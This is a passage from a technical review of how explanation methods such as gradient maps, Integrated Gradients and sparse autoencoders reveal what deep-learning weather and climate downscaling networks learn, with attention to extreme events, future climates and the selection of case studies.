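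Two findings support this view. *Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast* (2021) used 1,000 years of climate-model output to train networks to predict long heatwaves. Learning from less extreme heatwaves helped the networks predict the most extreme ones, which suggests that the two have much in common. *The Typicality of Regimes Associated with Northern Hemisphere Heatwaves* (2024) found that regional heat extremes tended to coincide with strong expressions of a few large-scale weather patterns. However, a single pattern left more than half of the variance across the hemisphere unexplained during the events, so the details may differ from one extreme to another. Both findings concern how similar extremes are to each other or to milder events, and neither study explained what a downscaling network does on such days.

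The shortage of extreme days in the training data supports the same conclusion, because a network has few examples from which to learn a separate rule for them. The three networks for Catalonia underestimated the heaviest rain, as one would expect if they had mainly learned the rules for ordinary days.

There is also evidence that a network can develop internal features for uncommon events. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down GraphCast's internal signals into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one place and time. One feature was active mainly near tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. Cyclones cover so little of the globe that points without one outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1. If the value at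 each point lies between 0 and 1, a mechanism that acts only at cyclone points could shift the average over all points by at most about 0.0001.

The researchers then changed the feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. The predicted hurricane grew stronger when they strengthened the feature and weaker when they weakened it. Moderate changes kept the storm's path and the balance between its winds and pressure roughly realistic, but a 50% increase produced a runaway storm that could not occur. Other cyclones responded similarly. This is better evidence than a match between a map and a storm, because it shows that changing the feature changes the forecast.

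Later work makes it less likely that GraphCast has one separate cyclone mechanism. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 205 cyclones and found that several features shared information about a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer and found a similar organisation each time, although the individual features differed. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the best cyclone feature was weak while the storm was forming, strong when it was well organised and weak again near the end. A feature that changes gradually with the storm is hard to classify as either a separate mechanism or a larger version of an ordinary one.

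Results from GraphCast also apply imperfectly to downscaling, because a regional rainfall network is trained on far fewer storms. Tropical cyclones are rare at any one place, but there was one somewhere on the globe at every time step that MacMillan and Ouellette sampled, so they were constantly present in GraphCast's training data.

In projections for 2006 to 2040, the North American temperature networks DeepESD and PAN mostly agreed with the global model. They began to diverge from it only in the far south of the domain, and only for the hottest days, those at the 98th percentile. Later in the century, the gap spread to average temperatures. It is hard to tell from these results alone whether the networks used a different rule on very hot days or applied their everyday rule to temperatures beyond those in the training data. The averaged maps for August cannot distinguish these explanations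 because they combine hot days with ordinary ones.

A researcher could test whether extremes involve a separate mechanism by comparing daily maps at increasing levels of rainfall. The maps should show gradients, because contributions grow with the input even if the rule stays the same. If extremes are larger versions of ordinary days, the gradient map for 60 mm of rain should look like the one for 15 mm under similar winds. If a separate mechanism is involved, the pattern should change. For example, humidity off the coast might become influential only above a certain rainfall. The difference has to exceed the usual variation between two equally large sets of ordinary rainy days, because two averages of 73 noisy maps will never match exactly.

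If the maps suggest that the network combines humid air and an onshore wind only in storms, the researcher could then test this by lowering the humidity, weakening the wind, and doing both, each time starting from the same stormy day. The drop in predicted rain from making both changes will equal the sum of the separate drops if the network only adds the two effects, and will differ from that sum if it uses them in combination. Repeating the test on ordinary rainy days would show whether the network combines them only in storms or whenever it predicts rain.

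Retraining the network without the wettest 2% of days would be a more direct test. If the new network gives similar rainfall and maps for those days, it can learn its rule without them, and the extremes are extensions of ordinary days. If the results differ more than those of two networks trained on all the days from different random starting weights, the original network learned something from the extremes that an average over the whole period would probably hide.

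## Averaging over the training, test or application period

A trained network's weights are fixed, so the same weather gives the same map in any year if the explanation method and baseline are the same. Averaged maps for two periods can therefore differ only if the periods contain different weather. A network may use a mechanism on 2% of days today but on many more in a warmer climate, so the choice of period can determine whether the averaged map shows it.

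### What each period's map can answer

A map averaged over the training period shows which inputs the network uses on the days it was trained on. The training period usually has the most days, so this map is the least noisy. It also includes the extremes the network learned from, though the network may have partly memorised those days.

Comparing maps averaged over the training and test periods shows whether the network uses its inputs in the same way on unseen days. Agreement between the maps does not prove that the learned relationships are sound, because a network that estimates Mexico's temperature from data over Hudson Bay will do so in both periods.

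A map averaged over the application period shows which learned relationships the network uses in a warmer climate. The network doesn't learn from this period's data, but it may depend heavily on a relationship that it rarely used before. A researcher who wants to know how the network produced a projection for 2080 needs this map.

### Separating more frequent extremes from a changed response

Suppose a researcher sorts the days into types, such as storm days and all other days. Let $p_k$ be the share of days of type $k$ in the first period and $m_k$ their mean map. Let $p'_k$ and $m'_k$ be the same quantities in the second period. The change in the averaged map is then

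$$\bar{S}' - \bar{S} = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,m_k + \sum_k p'_k\,(m'_k - m_k)$$

The first sum, the frequency term, measures the effect of some types of day becoming more or less common. The second, the response term, measures the effect of different maps within each type.

In the earlier example, humidity off the coast had a value of 0.8 on the 2% of days with storms and 0.05 on all others, which gave an average of 0.065. If storm days rise to 10%, the average becomes 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. Humidity now ranks above pressure, which stays at 0.10, although the network responds to each type of day as before. The same average could also arise in a different way:

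| Case | Share of storm days | Value on storm days | Value on other days | Average | Frequency term | Response term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old climate | 2% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.065 | – | – |
| More storms | 10% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.125 | +0.060 | 0 |
| Stronger influence on ordinary days | 2% | 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0 | +0.060 |
| More storms, weaker influence in each | 10% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.105 | +0.060 | −0.020 |

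The second and third cases have identical averages, so a researcher who compared only the averaged maps could not tell whether storms had become more common or the network had begun to use humidity on ordinary days.

A rise from 2% to 10% is realistic for hot days. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 °C, a warming of 3 °C raises the share of days above the old 98th percentile to just under 10%. Heavy rain will probably increase much less.

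Since the weights are fixed, a non-zero response term means that the days within a type have changed, not the network. For example, future storms may carry 14 grams of humidity where past storms carried 11, and the network may respond differently at 14 grams.

The split therefore depends on how the researcher defines the types. If extreme days are the top 2% of each period, their share is 2% in both periods, and the whole change ends up in the response term. A fixed threshold, such as the 98th percentile of the training years, avoids this. No rainfall observations exist for the future, so the researcher has to sort future days by the network's predictions or its inputs. Inputs are safer, because if the network underestimates heavy rain, sorting by its predictions would undercount the heavy-rain days.

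The split is also not unique, because it is equally valid to weight the frequency change by the future maps and the response change by the old shares. In the last case in the table, this gives +0.044 and −0.004. The two versions differ whenever frequency and response change together, so a careful study would report both.

### The periods that researchers chose

*Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* lists the training, test and application periods as options for averaging maps, and uses the test period. The implausible temperatures appeared most clearly in 2071 to 2100, but the test-period maps were still a useful warning because the flaw is present in every period.

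The maps had also shown the most distant influence in August, and the DeepESD and PAN projections did diverge from the GCM much more in August than in December. For the coldest days, at the 2nd percentile, all three networks stayed consistent with the GCM throughout the century. But the test-year maps could not show how large the August error would become, because those years contained few days as hot as August days in the 2080s.

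Baño-Medina and colleagues averaged their Alpine maps over the training period, which combined 1996–2005 with 2090–2099 to keep extrapolation out of the comparison. Their averaged map therefore gives equal weight to the past and future decades. In the humidity example, this would give humidity a value of (0.065 + 0.125) / 2 = 0.095. Humidity would then rank just below pressure, as it does in the old climate but not in the new one. Averaging each decade separately would have taken no extra computation and would have allowed the two to be compared.

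### Inputs outside the training range

A warmer climate gives the network inputs that were absent from its training data. *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this with temperature simulations for the contiguous United States. Compared with the training years (1951–2005), the temperature distribution becomes steadily warmer across 2006–2040, 2041–2070 and 2071–2099. The median and spread also change, so the shift affects ordinary days as well as extremes, and its size varies by region.

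The number of days outside the old range depends on how variable the local weather is. A training period of 31 years has about 2,850 summer days. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the hottest of these days lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4 °C, a warming of 3 °C puts about 0.4% of future summer days above that record. With a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, as might occur in the tropics, the same warming puts about 8% above it. This may be one reason why the North American networks failed first in the far south, where temperature varies least.

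Methods handle such days differently depending on their design. The analog method, an older form of statistical downscaling, finds the past day that most resembles the future one and returns the local value observed on that past day. Balmaceda-Huarte, Olmo and Bettolli (2023) note in *Regional climate projections of daily extreme temperatures in Argentina applying statistical downscaling* that this restricts the method to situations that occurred in the training period. Decision trees have a similar limit, because they return a constant value beyond their last split.

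A ReLU network can predict values beyond the previous record. Its output is piecewise linear, and far enough in any direction the last linear piece continues indefinitely. Few training days lie near that edge, so few examples determine the slope there. The gradient map for a record-breaking day shows this slope, but not how many training days, if any, determined it. The map may therefore look as clean as one for an ordinary day.

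A combination of inputs can also be new even when each input is within its training range. For example, a pressure pattern that used to bring cool air to Madrid in May may bring much warmer air in 2080. The training data may contain both the pattern and the temperature, but never together. A researcher can look for such cases by measuring each future day's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Days with no close neighbour should form a separate type in the decomposition, because there is no old mean map to compare them with.

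### What 40 models did with future extremes

Rampal and colleagues used CORDEX-ML-Bench, the benchmark that treats a regional model's simulation as reality, to measure how much future years in the training data matter for extremes. Thirteen institutions developed the 40 model configurations, each with one version trained on 1961 to 1980 and another trained on those years plus 2080 to 2099. The organisers withheld the correct values for the test periods so that nobody could tune a model to them. Rampal and colleagues then compared the changes that the models produced between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060 with those in the regional model.

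| | Alps | Southern Africa | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year: change in the regional model | +2.3 °C | +2.7 °C | +2.3 °C |
| Hottest day: most models trained on the past only | +1.5 to 2.0 °C | +1.5 to 2.0 °C | +1.5 to 2.0 °C |
| Wettest day of the year: change in the regional model | +7.5% | +18.2% | +18.5% |
| Wettest day: most models trained on the past only | +2 to 8% | +2 to 8% | +2 to 8% |

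With future years in the training data, most models came within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the correct change for the hottest day. For the wettest day, the predicted increases grew by about five percentage points, but most models still predicted too small an increase, particularly in New Zealand and Southern Africa. The error at individual grid points fell only slightly, from 11–27% to 10–22%. Single storms strongly affect the local pattern of change, which makes the pattern hard for any model to match.

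For temperature, the rankings of the models trained only on the past also changed between periods. Some that scored well on 1981 to 2010 scored badly on 2041 to 2060, and others did the reverse. These reversals largely disappeared when the training data included the future. An averaged map from past years calls for the same caution as scores from those years, because it describes the network on the same kind of days.

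The versions with future years had 40 years of training data and the others only 20, so the extra data might explain part of the gain. Rampal and colleagues think this effect is secondary, because both versions scored similarly on the held-out past years. They also expect larger errors in practice, because a real projection uses GCM fields as inputs, while the benchmark inputs matched the regional model exactly.

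Training on future years does not solve the problem of rare events either. In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) trained four rainfall emulators for France and north-eastern Spain on data simulated for 1951 to 2100 under high emissions. They tested the emulators on a lower-emission scenario, where the climate was mostly milder than in the warmest training years. Three of the emulators could generate a range of possible rainfall fields for each day. The two most elaborate reproduced the long-term statistics well, including the frequency of heavy rain. Yet none of the four consistently covered the most extreme events that the regional model simulated. Some of the missing rain probably depends on details that the coarse inputs do not contain, so no explanation map over those inputs could locate its cause.

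### Biased inputs and an old baseline

A test-period map and an application-period map differ in both climate and input data, because the test inputs come from a reanalysis and the application inputs from a GCM. If the GCM places storms too far south, the averaged map will shift south even without any climate change.

Researchers correct part of this error before they run the network. In a study of 101 Argentine weather stations, Balmaceda-Huarte, Olmo and Bettolli first adjusted the monthly mean and variance of each GCM's past fields to match the reanalysis. For the future fields, they removed the projected change, applied the correction and then added the change back. This preserves the GCM's warming trend, including any error in it. The correction also does not move misplaced storms, because it treats the statistics of each variable separately.

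The remaining bias passes through the network. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that temperature errors in the GCM fields carried over largely unchanged to the emulated surface temperatures. Two of their GCMs, NorESM and CNRM, had errors of opposite sign relative to the regional model. Adjusting CNRM's fields to match those of NorESM would have made the emulator's warm error worse. An attribution method such as IG cannot distinguish such a bias from weather, so a cell that is 2 °C too warm contributes to the map as if the air had been that warm.

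A simple safeguard is to compute averaged maps for the past reanalysis, the GCM's simulation of the same years, and the GCM's simulation of the future. The difference between the two past maps shows the effect of the GCM's errors, plus some noise because its sequence of weather is different. The difference between the GCM's past and future maps shows the effect of climate change as that GCM simulates it, and the decomposition into frequency and response should use only this difference.

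The baseline causes a separate problem. In the North American study, the researchers standardised past and future inputs with the mean and variance of the training period. If IG then uses zero as its baseline, it compares every day in 2085 with the average climate of around 1990. Suppose that the output rises by 0.5 °C for each degree in one cell, and that on one day this cell is 5 °C above its old mean, with 3.5 °C of that due to warming. The cell's contribution is 2.5 °C, of which 1.75 °C reflects the warming and 0.75 °C the day's weather. A map averaged over 30 such years mostly shows where the air has warmed.

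Replacing the old mean $b$ with the future mean $b'$ removes the warming from the map, which is useful for studying future weather but not for explaining the projected change. A researcher can keep both by splitting the path in two:

$$f(x) - f(b) = \big[f(b') - f(b)\big] + \big[f(x) - f(b')\big]$$

IG divides each bracket among the input cells. The first bracket gives the same map for every day, showing the effect of average warming. The second gives a separate map for each day, showing the effect of that day's weather relative to its own climate.

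The way a network standardises its inputs can also hide the warming. One U-Net in CORDEX-ML-Bench rescales each day's field by that day's average and spread over the region, and receives these two numbers as extra inputs. Warming that is uniform across the region reaches the network only through the extra inputs, so a map that covers only the grid cells would miss it.

### Comparing maps of the past and the future

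Direct comparisons of a downscaling network's maps in past and future climates seem to be rare. The closest example comes from a different task. In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to identify the decade of a global map of annual mean temperature. They used simulations from 29 climate models for 1920 to 2099, training on 23 models and testing on the other six. They explained the network's predictions with LRP and found that the regions that best indicate climate change vary over time. The coefficients of a linear regression could not have shown this, because each grid point has a single coefficient for all years.

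The design used by Barnes and colleagues avoids extrapolation, since the training data covered every decade. However, they traced relevance back from the most probable decade for each year, so the maps for 1990 and 2090 explain different outputs of the network. Part of the difference between such maps may come from this change of output. In downscaling, the output stays the same, for example the temperature in Seville, so comparisons between periods are easier to interpret.

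In their study of South America, *On the use of convolutional neural networks for downscaling daily temperatures*, Balmaceda Huarte, Baño Medina and colleagues (2023) used explanation methods to show that their networks handled strongly correlated inputs better than conventional linear models did. In a separate test that treated simulated data as reality, the networks extrapolated well, especially those with linear activation functions. Those networks are linear throughout, so their sensitivities cannot change with the climate. That they extrapolated best bears on whether the maps should change at all.

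Glatstein, Balmaceda-Huarte and Bettolli (2025), in *Downscaling a heat stress index in southern South America using deep-learning*, report that the choice of activation function adds uncertainty to future projections. They trained networks on the summers of 1991 to 2020 and tested them on four later summers. The networks performed best with the smaller input area. With the larger area, the linear networks did better than those with rectifiers, and the gap between them grew. This fits the concern that a flexible network with distant inputs learns relationships that do not last, though four summers are a short test.

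Linear networks suit temperature because it follows the air above fairly directly, but they do not suit rain, which may require humidity and an onshore wind together. A linear network cannot represent that combination, so for rain some change in the maps between climates may be correct.

Researchers could use CORDEX-ML-Bench to find out which changes are correct, because each configuration has one version trained only on the past and another also trained on the future. They could compute the maps of both versions for the same days of 2041 to 2060, with the same baseline. If the version trained on the past relied more on pressure and less on temperature, this could explain why it underestimates the warming, since pressure patterns carry little direct information about how warm the air is. If the two maps had the same pattern but the predictions still differed, the more likely fault would be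 the strength of the response, not the choice of inputs. The researchers should keep the raw values, because daily scaling would hide a response that was too weak everywhere.

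## Explaining one extreme event at a time

The map of a single day shows where the storm was, whether each input raised or lowered the output, and when that input mattered. Averaging removes these details. A researcher can lay the map over that day's weather chart and compare it with what meteorologists know about the event. But one day may be a poor sample of the network's behaviour, especially if someone picked it because its map looked good.

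### What one day's map keeps

*GeoXplain* works through an example with Aurora, Microsoft's weather network. A scientist wants to know why Aurora predicted humid air about 1.5 km above Zurich during a warm spell in July 2024. The Integrated Gradients (IG) map shows a positive contribution from the temperature south-east of Zurich and a negative one from a region near Lyon. The scientist then extends the forecast and computes how the initial weather influenced the predicted humidity at later times. The patches near Zurich weaken, and stronger ones appear over western France and northern Spain. The wind blew steadily from there towards Zurich, so the network may be following the moving air.

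On a day with an easterly wind, the influential region would probably lie over Austria instead. An average of the two days' maps would show two fainter patches, but not which wind each patch was linked to.

A single-event map explains the rain that the network predicted, which may be far less than the rain that fell. Rampal, Gibson and colleagues studied rainfall extremes over New Zealand in *High-resolution downscaling with interpretable deep learning* (2022). Later work cites this study among those in which downscaling networks trained on observations underestimate the most intense rain. Suppose that 120 mm fell and the network predicted 60 mm. The IG contributions add up to 60 mm minus the prediction for the baseline, so the map does not account for the missing 60 mm. To find out why the network fell short, a researcher would need to compare this map with another, such as one for a similar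 storm for which the network did predict 120 mm.

### A storm that two kinds of model explain alike

Cyclone Xynthia struck western Europe in late February 2010 and killed more than 50 people. It formed south of the Azores on the edge of an atmospheric river about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide. It strengthened rapidly as it passed Portugal and northern Spain, and reached western France on 28 February with winds above 30 m/s. In 2014, James Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical weather model, to trace which atmospheric features most influenced the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later.

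Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, repeated the analysis with the neural network SFNO. The network forecasts 73 variables for the whole globe, six hours at a time, so they ran it six times in a row from noon on 26 February. They calculated the average kinetic energy of the predicted wind over the Bay of Biscay, then backpropagated from this average through all six steps to the starting fields.

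Both models were sensitive to the same feature, a filament of moist air about 40 km wide inside the atmospheric river. More moisture in the filament strengthened the winds 36 hours later, and so did less moisture on either side of it. The winds therefore depended on the contrast between moist and drier air. The temperature sensitivities lay along the same filament, and both models showed an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind west of Portugal.

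The network's maps matched the physical model's more closely in the filament's position and shape than in its width. SFNO's grid cells are up to 28 km wide, so the filament spans only one or two of them, and the network's maps were coarser. Their peaks were also generally lower, although the total sensitivity over the whole map was similar. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that the network gives some influence to irrelevant features, which would spread part of the total thinly over many cells.

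The timing was also plausible. In maps for forecasts 24, 36 and 48 hours ahead, the influential areas moved further west as the forecast grew longer, as one would expect because weather at these latitudes mostly travels east.

They then changed the initial weather in the direction the map indicated, by amounts similar to the usual uncertainty in the observed state of the atmosphere (at most about 1 m/s for wind and 1 °C for temperature). The resulting changes in kinetic energy followed the storm and grew from 5–25 m²/s² after 12 hours to 15–50 m²/s² after 36 hours. Reversing the changes had almost the opposite effect. When they applied the same changes 20 degrees further west, where the map showed little sensitivity, the forecast hardly differed from the original. This control shows that the effect depends on the location the map highlights, and that adding moisture just anywhere does not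 strengthen the storm.

### Where the Xynthia maps were wrong or unclear

Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different estimates of the initial weather and used different grids and variables. For example, the team had to compare SFNO's sensitivity to relative humidity with the physical model's sensitivity to specific humidity. Relative humidity also depends on temperature, so the two quantities can respond differently to the same weather.

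The network's map also showed an influence high in the atmosphere for which the researchers knew no physical reason. SFNO also depended very strongly on geopotential, which describes the height of the pressure surfaces, and this partly masked the influence of the other variables. The physical model derives geopotential from its other variables, but SFNO receives it as a separate input and can rely on it directly. This may be why sea-level pressure changed less in the network than in the physical model when the researchers altered the initial weather. They found the same dependence in two typhoons, Lupit and Nuri, so it is probably a general property of the network.

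In the study's figures, each variable has its own colour scale, which makes the patterns visible but can make a weak influence look as strong as a powerful one. The researchers therefore also show the variables on a common scale, where geopotential clearly dominates. Without the common scale, a hasty reader might have concluded that moisture was the network's main source of information.

Xynthia was also part of SFNO's training data. The researchers argue that this hardly matters because the storm appeared in only about one in 10,000 training samples and covered 0.06% of the global grid. They add that coherent physical links would be evidence that the network generalises, while an unphysical pattern would suggest overfitting. But their map contained a coherent filament and an unexplained signal high above it, so this test is inconclusive. Using a comparable storm from after 2015, when the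 training data end, would avoid the problem.

### A less favourable comparison

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) reports a similar comparison with a worse result. Data assimilation combines observations with a forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. One common method needs gradients to correct the initial weather, so wrong gradients would lead to wrong corrections.

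One study tested two Google networks, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, against MPAS-A, a physical weather model with an adjoint. NeuralGCM solves the equations of large-scale air motion with conventional methods and uses neural networks only for smaller processes such as cloud formation. For 1 January 2022, the study computed how the temperature at a point in the core of a jet stream depended on the weather six hours earlier.

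GraphCast's map had three faults:

- The temperature at the point depended on the earlier temperature at exactly the same point and nowhere upstream. Air in a jet stream of 50 m/s travels more than 1,000 km in six hours, so most of the influence should have come from further west, as it did in MPAS-A.
- The sensitivity to humidity had a plausible horizontal pattern but was about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A.
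- The sensitivity to the west–east wind resembled that of MPAS-A on a horizontal map, but a vertical section showed noise at many heights.

NeuralGCM showed a sensible upstream influence, probably because of its physical core, but also had noise at several heights, especially for temperature.

Tian and colleagues ruled out a calculation error by computing the same quantity forwards with the tangent-linear model and backwards with the adjoint. The two results agreed to 15 digits, so the maps described GraphCast correctly, and the faults were in what the model had learned.

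### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect, so they do not show that SFNO is a better model than GraphCast:

| | Xynthia study | GraphCast study |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | A severe cyclone | A jet stream on an ordinary winter day |
| Output | Average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay | Temperature at one point |
| Time between input and output | 36 hours | 6 hours |
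| Physical reference | Adjoint that includes clouds and rain | Adjoint without clouds, rain or radiation |
| Result for moisture | Similar pattern, lower peaks | Similar horizontal pattern, about ten times as strong |

The physical reference matters most for humidity. When water vapour condenses, it releases heat, which can strengthen a storm. The adjoint of COAMPS includes this process, but the adjoint of MPAS-A describes only the large-scale motion of the air, so its sensitivity to humidity may be too low. GraphCast learned from weather in which vapour condenses, so some of the tenfold difference could come from a real process that the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out.

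This probably does not explain the whole difference. The strongest humidity signals in GraphCast lay mainly above about 10 km, where the air holds very little water vapour, so condensation can release little heat. But a gradient gives the effect per unit of humidity, and one gram per kilogram would be an enormous change at that height, so a large gradient there may have little effect on a real forecast. Multiplying each gradient by the typical variation of humidity at its height would show how much the excess matters in practice.

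The missing clouds also cannot explain why GraphCast's temperature forecast depended on one spot. That may have more to do with its design, since the model predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current value. Unless the network learns to cancel the old value exactly, some of its influence stays at the same spot.

Chen and colleagues warn that in comparisons like this, a mismatch between the maps may come from differences between the network and the physical model in variables, resolution or initial weather. They avoided the problem in their convection experiment by training the networks on simulations from the same model that supplied the adjoint.

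Their experiment also shows how much the choice of case can matter. The best network's maps had a similarity to the adjoint above 0.7 in all test simulations but one. Another network averaged about 0.5, with a wide spread, so a test on a single simulation could have made it look fairly good or quite poor. The Xynthia and GraphCast results each rest mainly on a single case.

### Heavy rain at the edge of the radar

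Sometimes a single map reveals a problem that people can diagnose without a physical model. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with forecasters and other experts in South Korea to explain a network that predicts rain from radar images. The network receives seven images taken ten minutes apart and predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. The forecasters particularly wanted to see the early signs of growing storms, so they would know which places to watch.

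The researchers compared several explanation methods by deleting the inputs that each method ranked highest and measuring how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell fastest with IG, so they used it to explain three extreme rain events from the summer of 2020 and discussed the maps with outside experts.

In the first case, a storm system was moving from west to east along a monsoon front. The map had its highest values along the edge of the radar's coverage, probably because the system was arriving from outside it. Kim and colleagues call this an artefact. The network's use of the edge may still have been sensible, because an approaching system first becomes visible there. But a forecaster would be wrong to read the high values as marking where the storm formed.

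The other two cases were cyclones. In one, the map seemed to highlight rain cells that were breaking up as they moved against the direction of the cold front. In the other, it highlighted the area over the Taebaek Mountains where moist air from the seas on both sides of Korea met and rose.

The researchers also averaged the maps of 75 samples to find out how far from a location the input data still affect the network's rain prediction there. In principle, each output can depend on an area of 398 by 398 km, but the average showed that the network mostly used about 300 by 300 km, or roughly 150 km in each direction. Areas to the west had more influence, which fits the prevailing westerly winds.

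The average also shows how far the network's view usually extends, which gives context for the artefact on the single-day map. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers 150 km in two and a half hours, so forecasts further ahead may be guesses about rain still outside that view. The network's score for heavy rain, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.60 one hour ahead to 0.13 six hours ahead.

### A drought and the same place a year earlier

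A map of an extreme day is easier to interpret next to a map of an ordinary one. Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for vegetation in *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events*. They trained a network on about 40,000 small image sequences from the Sentinel-2 satellites, each covering 2.5 by 2.5 km, together with weather data, land cover and elevation. The network predicts the satellite image five days ahead, and the researchers calculate an index of vegetation greenness from this prediction. The network explained about 91% of the variance in the test data.

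They then explained its predictions for the combined heatwave and drought in central South America in October 2020, and for the same area exactly one year earlier. They gave both local and global explanations.

Under normal conditions, average temperature and surface pressure were generally the best predictors. During the event, the best predictors were the lowest values of evaporation and latent heat flux, measured as departures from normal. Latent heat flux is the heat that leaves the ground when water evaporates, so it makes sense that both matter when the soil dries out. The attributions also began to change before the event, and Pellicer-Valero and colleagues suggest that this might help estimate how long such an event takes to develop.

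This looks like a rare-day mechanism, but larger inputs could also explain it. Contributions grow with the inputs even if the network's rule stays the same, and a drought brings much larger departures from normal than an ordinary year. Comparing gradients from the two years would help separate the two explanations.

The network's weather inputs cover the five days after the satellite image, on the assumption that a good forecast would be available. If an attribution changes less than five days before the drought, the change may therefore reflect drought conditions already in the inputs.

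Comparing the attribution map for a drought with the map for the same place and month a year earlier is better than looking at the drought map alone, because neither place nor season can account for the difference. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the drought from ordinary differences between one October and another. Comparing the drought with several ordinary Octobers would show how much the attributions vary without a drought.

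### How researchers choose their events

These studies chose their cases in different ways. Baño-Medina and colleagues chose Xynthia because a physical analysis already existed. This is a good reason, since it fixed the reference before anyone had seen the network's map. But it also favours famous storms, and the earlier analysis had already shown that moisture mattered for Xynthia. The network also forecast the storm well. Its typical error for kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay was 58 m²/s², compared with 82 m²/s² for Europe's leading physical model, although the errors were measured against a reanalysis that favoured the network.

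Kim and colleagues selected extreme cases to match recognisable physical processes with patterns in the maps. This is a reasonable way to show forecasters what such a map can look like, but it is a poor test of how often the maps make sense, because cases without a recognisable process are unlikely to appear. The three cases were a monsoon front and two cyclones, all large, organised systems. None was an isolated thunderstorm, although the researchers used 53 samples of that type from 2020 to train and test a separate classifier.

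Explaining only events that a network predicted well leaves out the cases from which developers could learn most. If a network missed a flood, its map might show that the moist air offshore had no effect on the prediction, or too small an effect. The map for a false alarm could reveal a pattern that the network wrongly associates with heavy rain. Explaining one hit, one miss and one false alarm, each picked at random, would take no more computation than explaining three hand-picked hits.

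Single-event studies are likely to become more common because backpropagation makes gradients easy to obtain. In *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events*, Hakim (2026) lists possible uses that include "gray swans" and producing extreme events outside the range of past data. Such events have not been observed, so researchers would have to judge the maps using general physical knowledge or a physical model.

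### What one good map is worth

Suppose a network's maps make physical sense on only one extreme day in ten. A researcher who looks through 20 extreme days has an 88% chance of finding at least one sensible map. Publishing only that map would hide the other 19 from readers.

Even a randomly chosen event gives little information about the success rate. If the map for one random event makes sense, that rules out only success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level. Three sensible maps out of three rule out rates below 37%, and ten out of ten rule out rates below 74%. It takes 59 successes without a failure to show that the rate is above 95%. The obvious remedy is to explain every event in a record, which becomes practical when a computer can judge the maps.

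The strictness of the test matters as well as the number of events. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a network is as likely to be sound as flawed, and a sound network gives a plausible map 90% of the time. If a flawed network also gives one 60% of the time, because the area around a storm nearly always stands out, then one plausible map raises the probability that the network is sound from 50% to only 60%. If the test is so strict that a flawed network passes only 10% of the time, one plausible map raises it to 90%.

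The Xynthia result is stronger evidence than a single storm might suggest, because the map had to match a narrow filament, the drier strips beside it and an S-shaped wind pattern, all in the right places. A flawed network would be unlikely to do this by accident. In the Korean mountain case, the map only had to highlight an area where air was rising and rain was likely, which a poor network might also do.

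### Noise and the pull of textbook physics

A single map comes with no estimate of its uncertainty. A bright patch might disappear if the weather were slightly different or if the network had been trained from different random weights. Researchers can find out which features are stable by repeating the calculation with each of these changes.

In the Zurich example, the scientist also applies a second explanation method, RISE, which masks random parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. RISE highlights similar regions, so the patches probably do not depend on the path that IG takes from its baseline. But both methods explain the same network, so both could show a false relationship if Aurora had learned one. *GeoXplain* also reports that scrambling all of Aurora's weights removed the learned structure from the maps. This confirms that the patterns come from what the network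 learned, but not that what it learned is correct.

People also tend to accept a map that matches what they already believe. Higgs and colleagues note that an explanation can agree with a scientist's prior understanding and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction, and that experts may reasonably disagree about the same map. In the Xynthia study, for example, the researchers treated the filament as learned physics and the signal high in the atmosphere as probably spurious, partly because they knew of a mechanism only for the filament. They were probably right, and the physical model supported their reading of the filament. Without such a reference, researchers who judge maps this way would accept every expected feature as learned physics and dismiss every unexpected one as noise.

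Interactive tools can make this worse. In the Zurich example, the scientist compares the map with fields of humidity, temperature and wind, and finds some that line up with the highlighted regions. If each of five fields independently has a 20% chance of seeming to match by accident, the chance that at least one does is 67%. *GeoXplain* warns that visual agreement is not sufficient evidence of a physical mechanism. Its developers have not yet evaluated the design with weather or climate scientists.

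An explanation can increase users' trust even if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that their explanations increased users' trust and made the forecasts more useful for decisions. They also found that users preferred intuitive explanations to those from explanation algorithms, so a forecaster may find a simple, familiar picture more convincing than an accurate one.

A partial remedy is to write down the expected pattern before computing the map. For a flood in Catalonia, a meteorologist could state that humidity over the western Mediterranean should raise the predicted rain, and that the influence should lie upwind and weaken if the wind turns offshore. The map could then clearly contradict these expectations. Asking meteorologists to pick out the flood's map from a set of unlabelled maps that includes other rainy days would show whether it matches this flood in particular or heavy rain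 in general.

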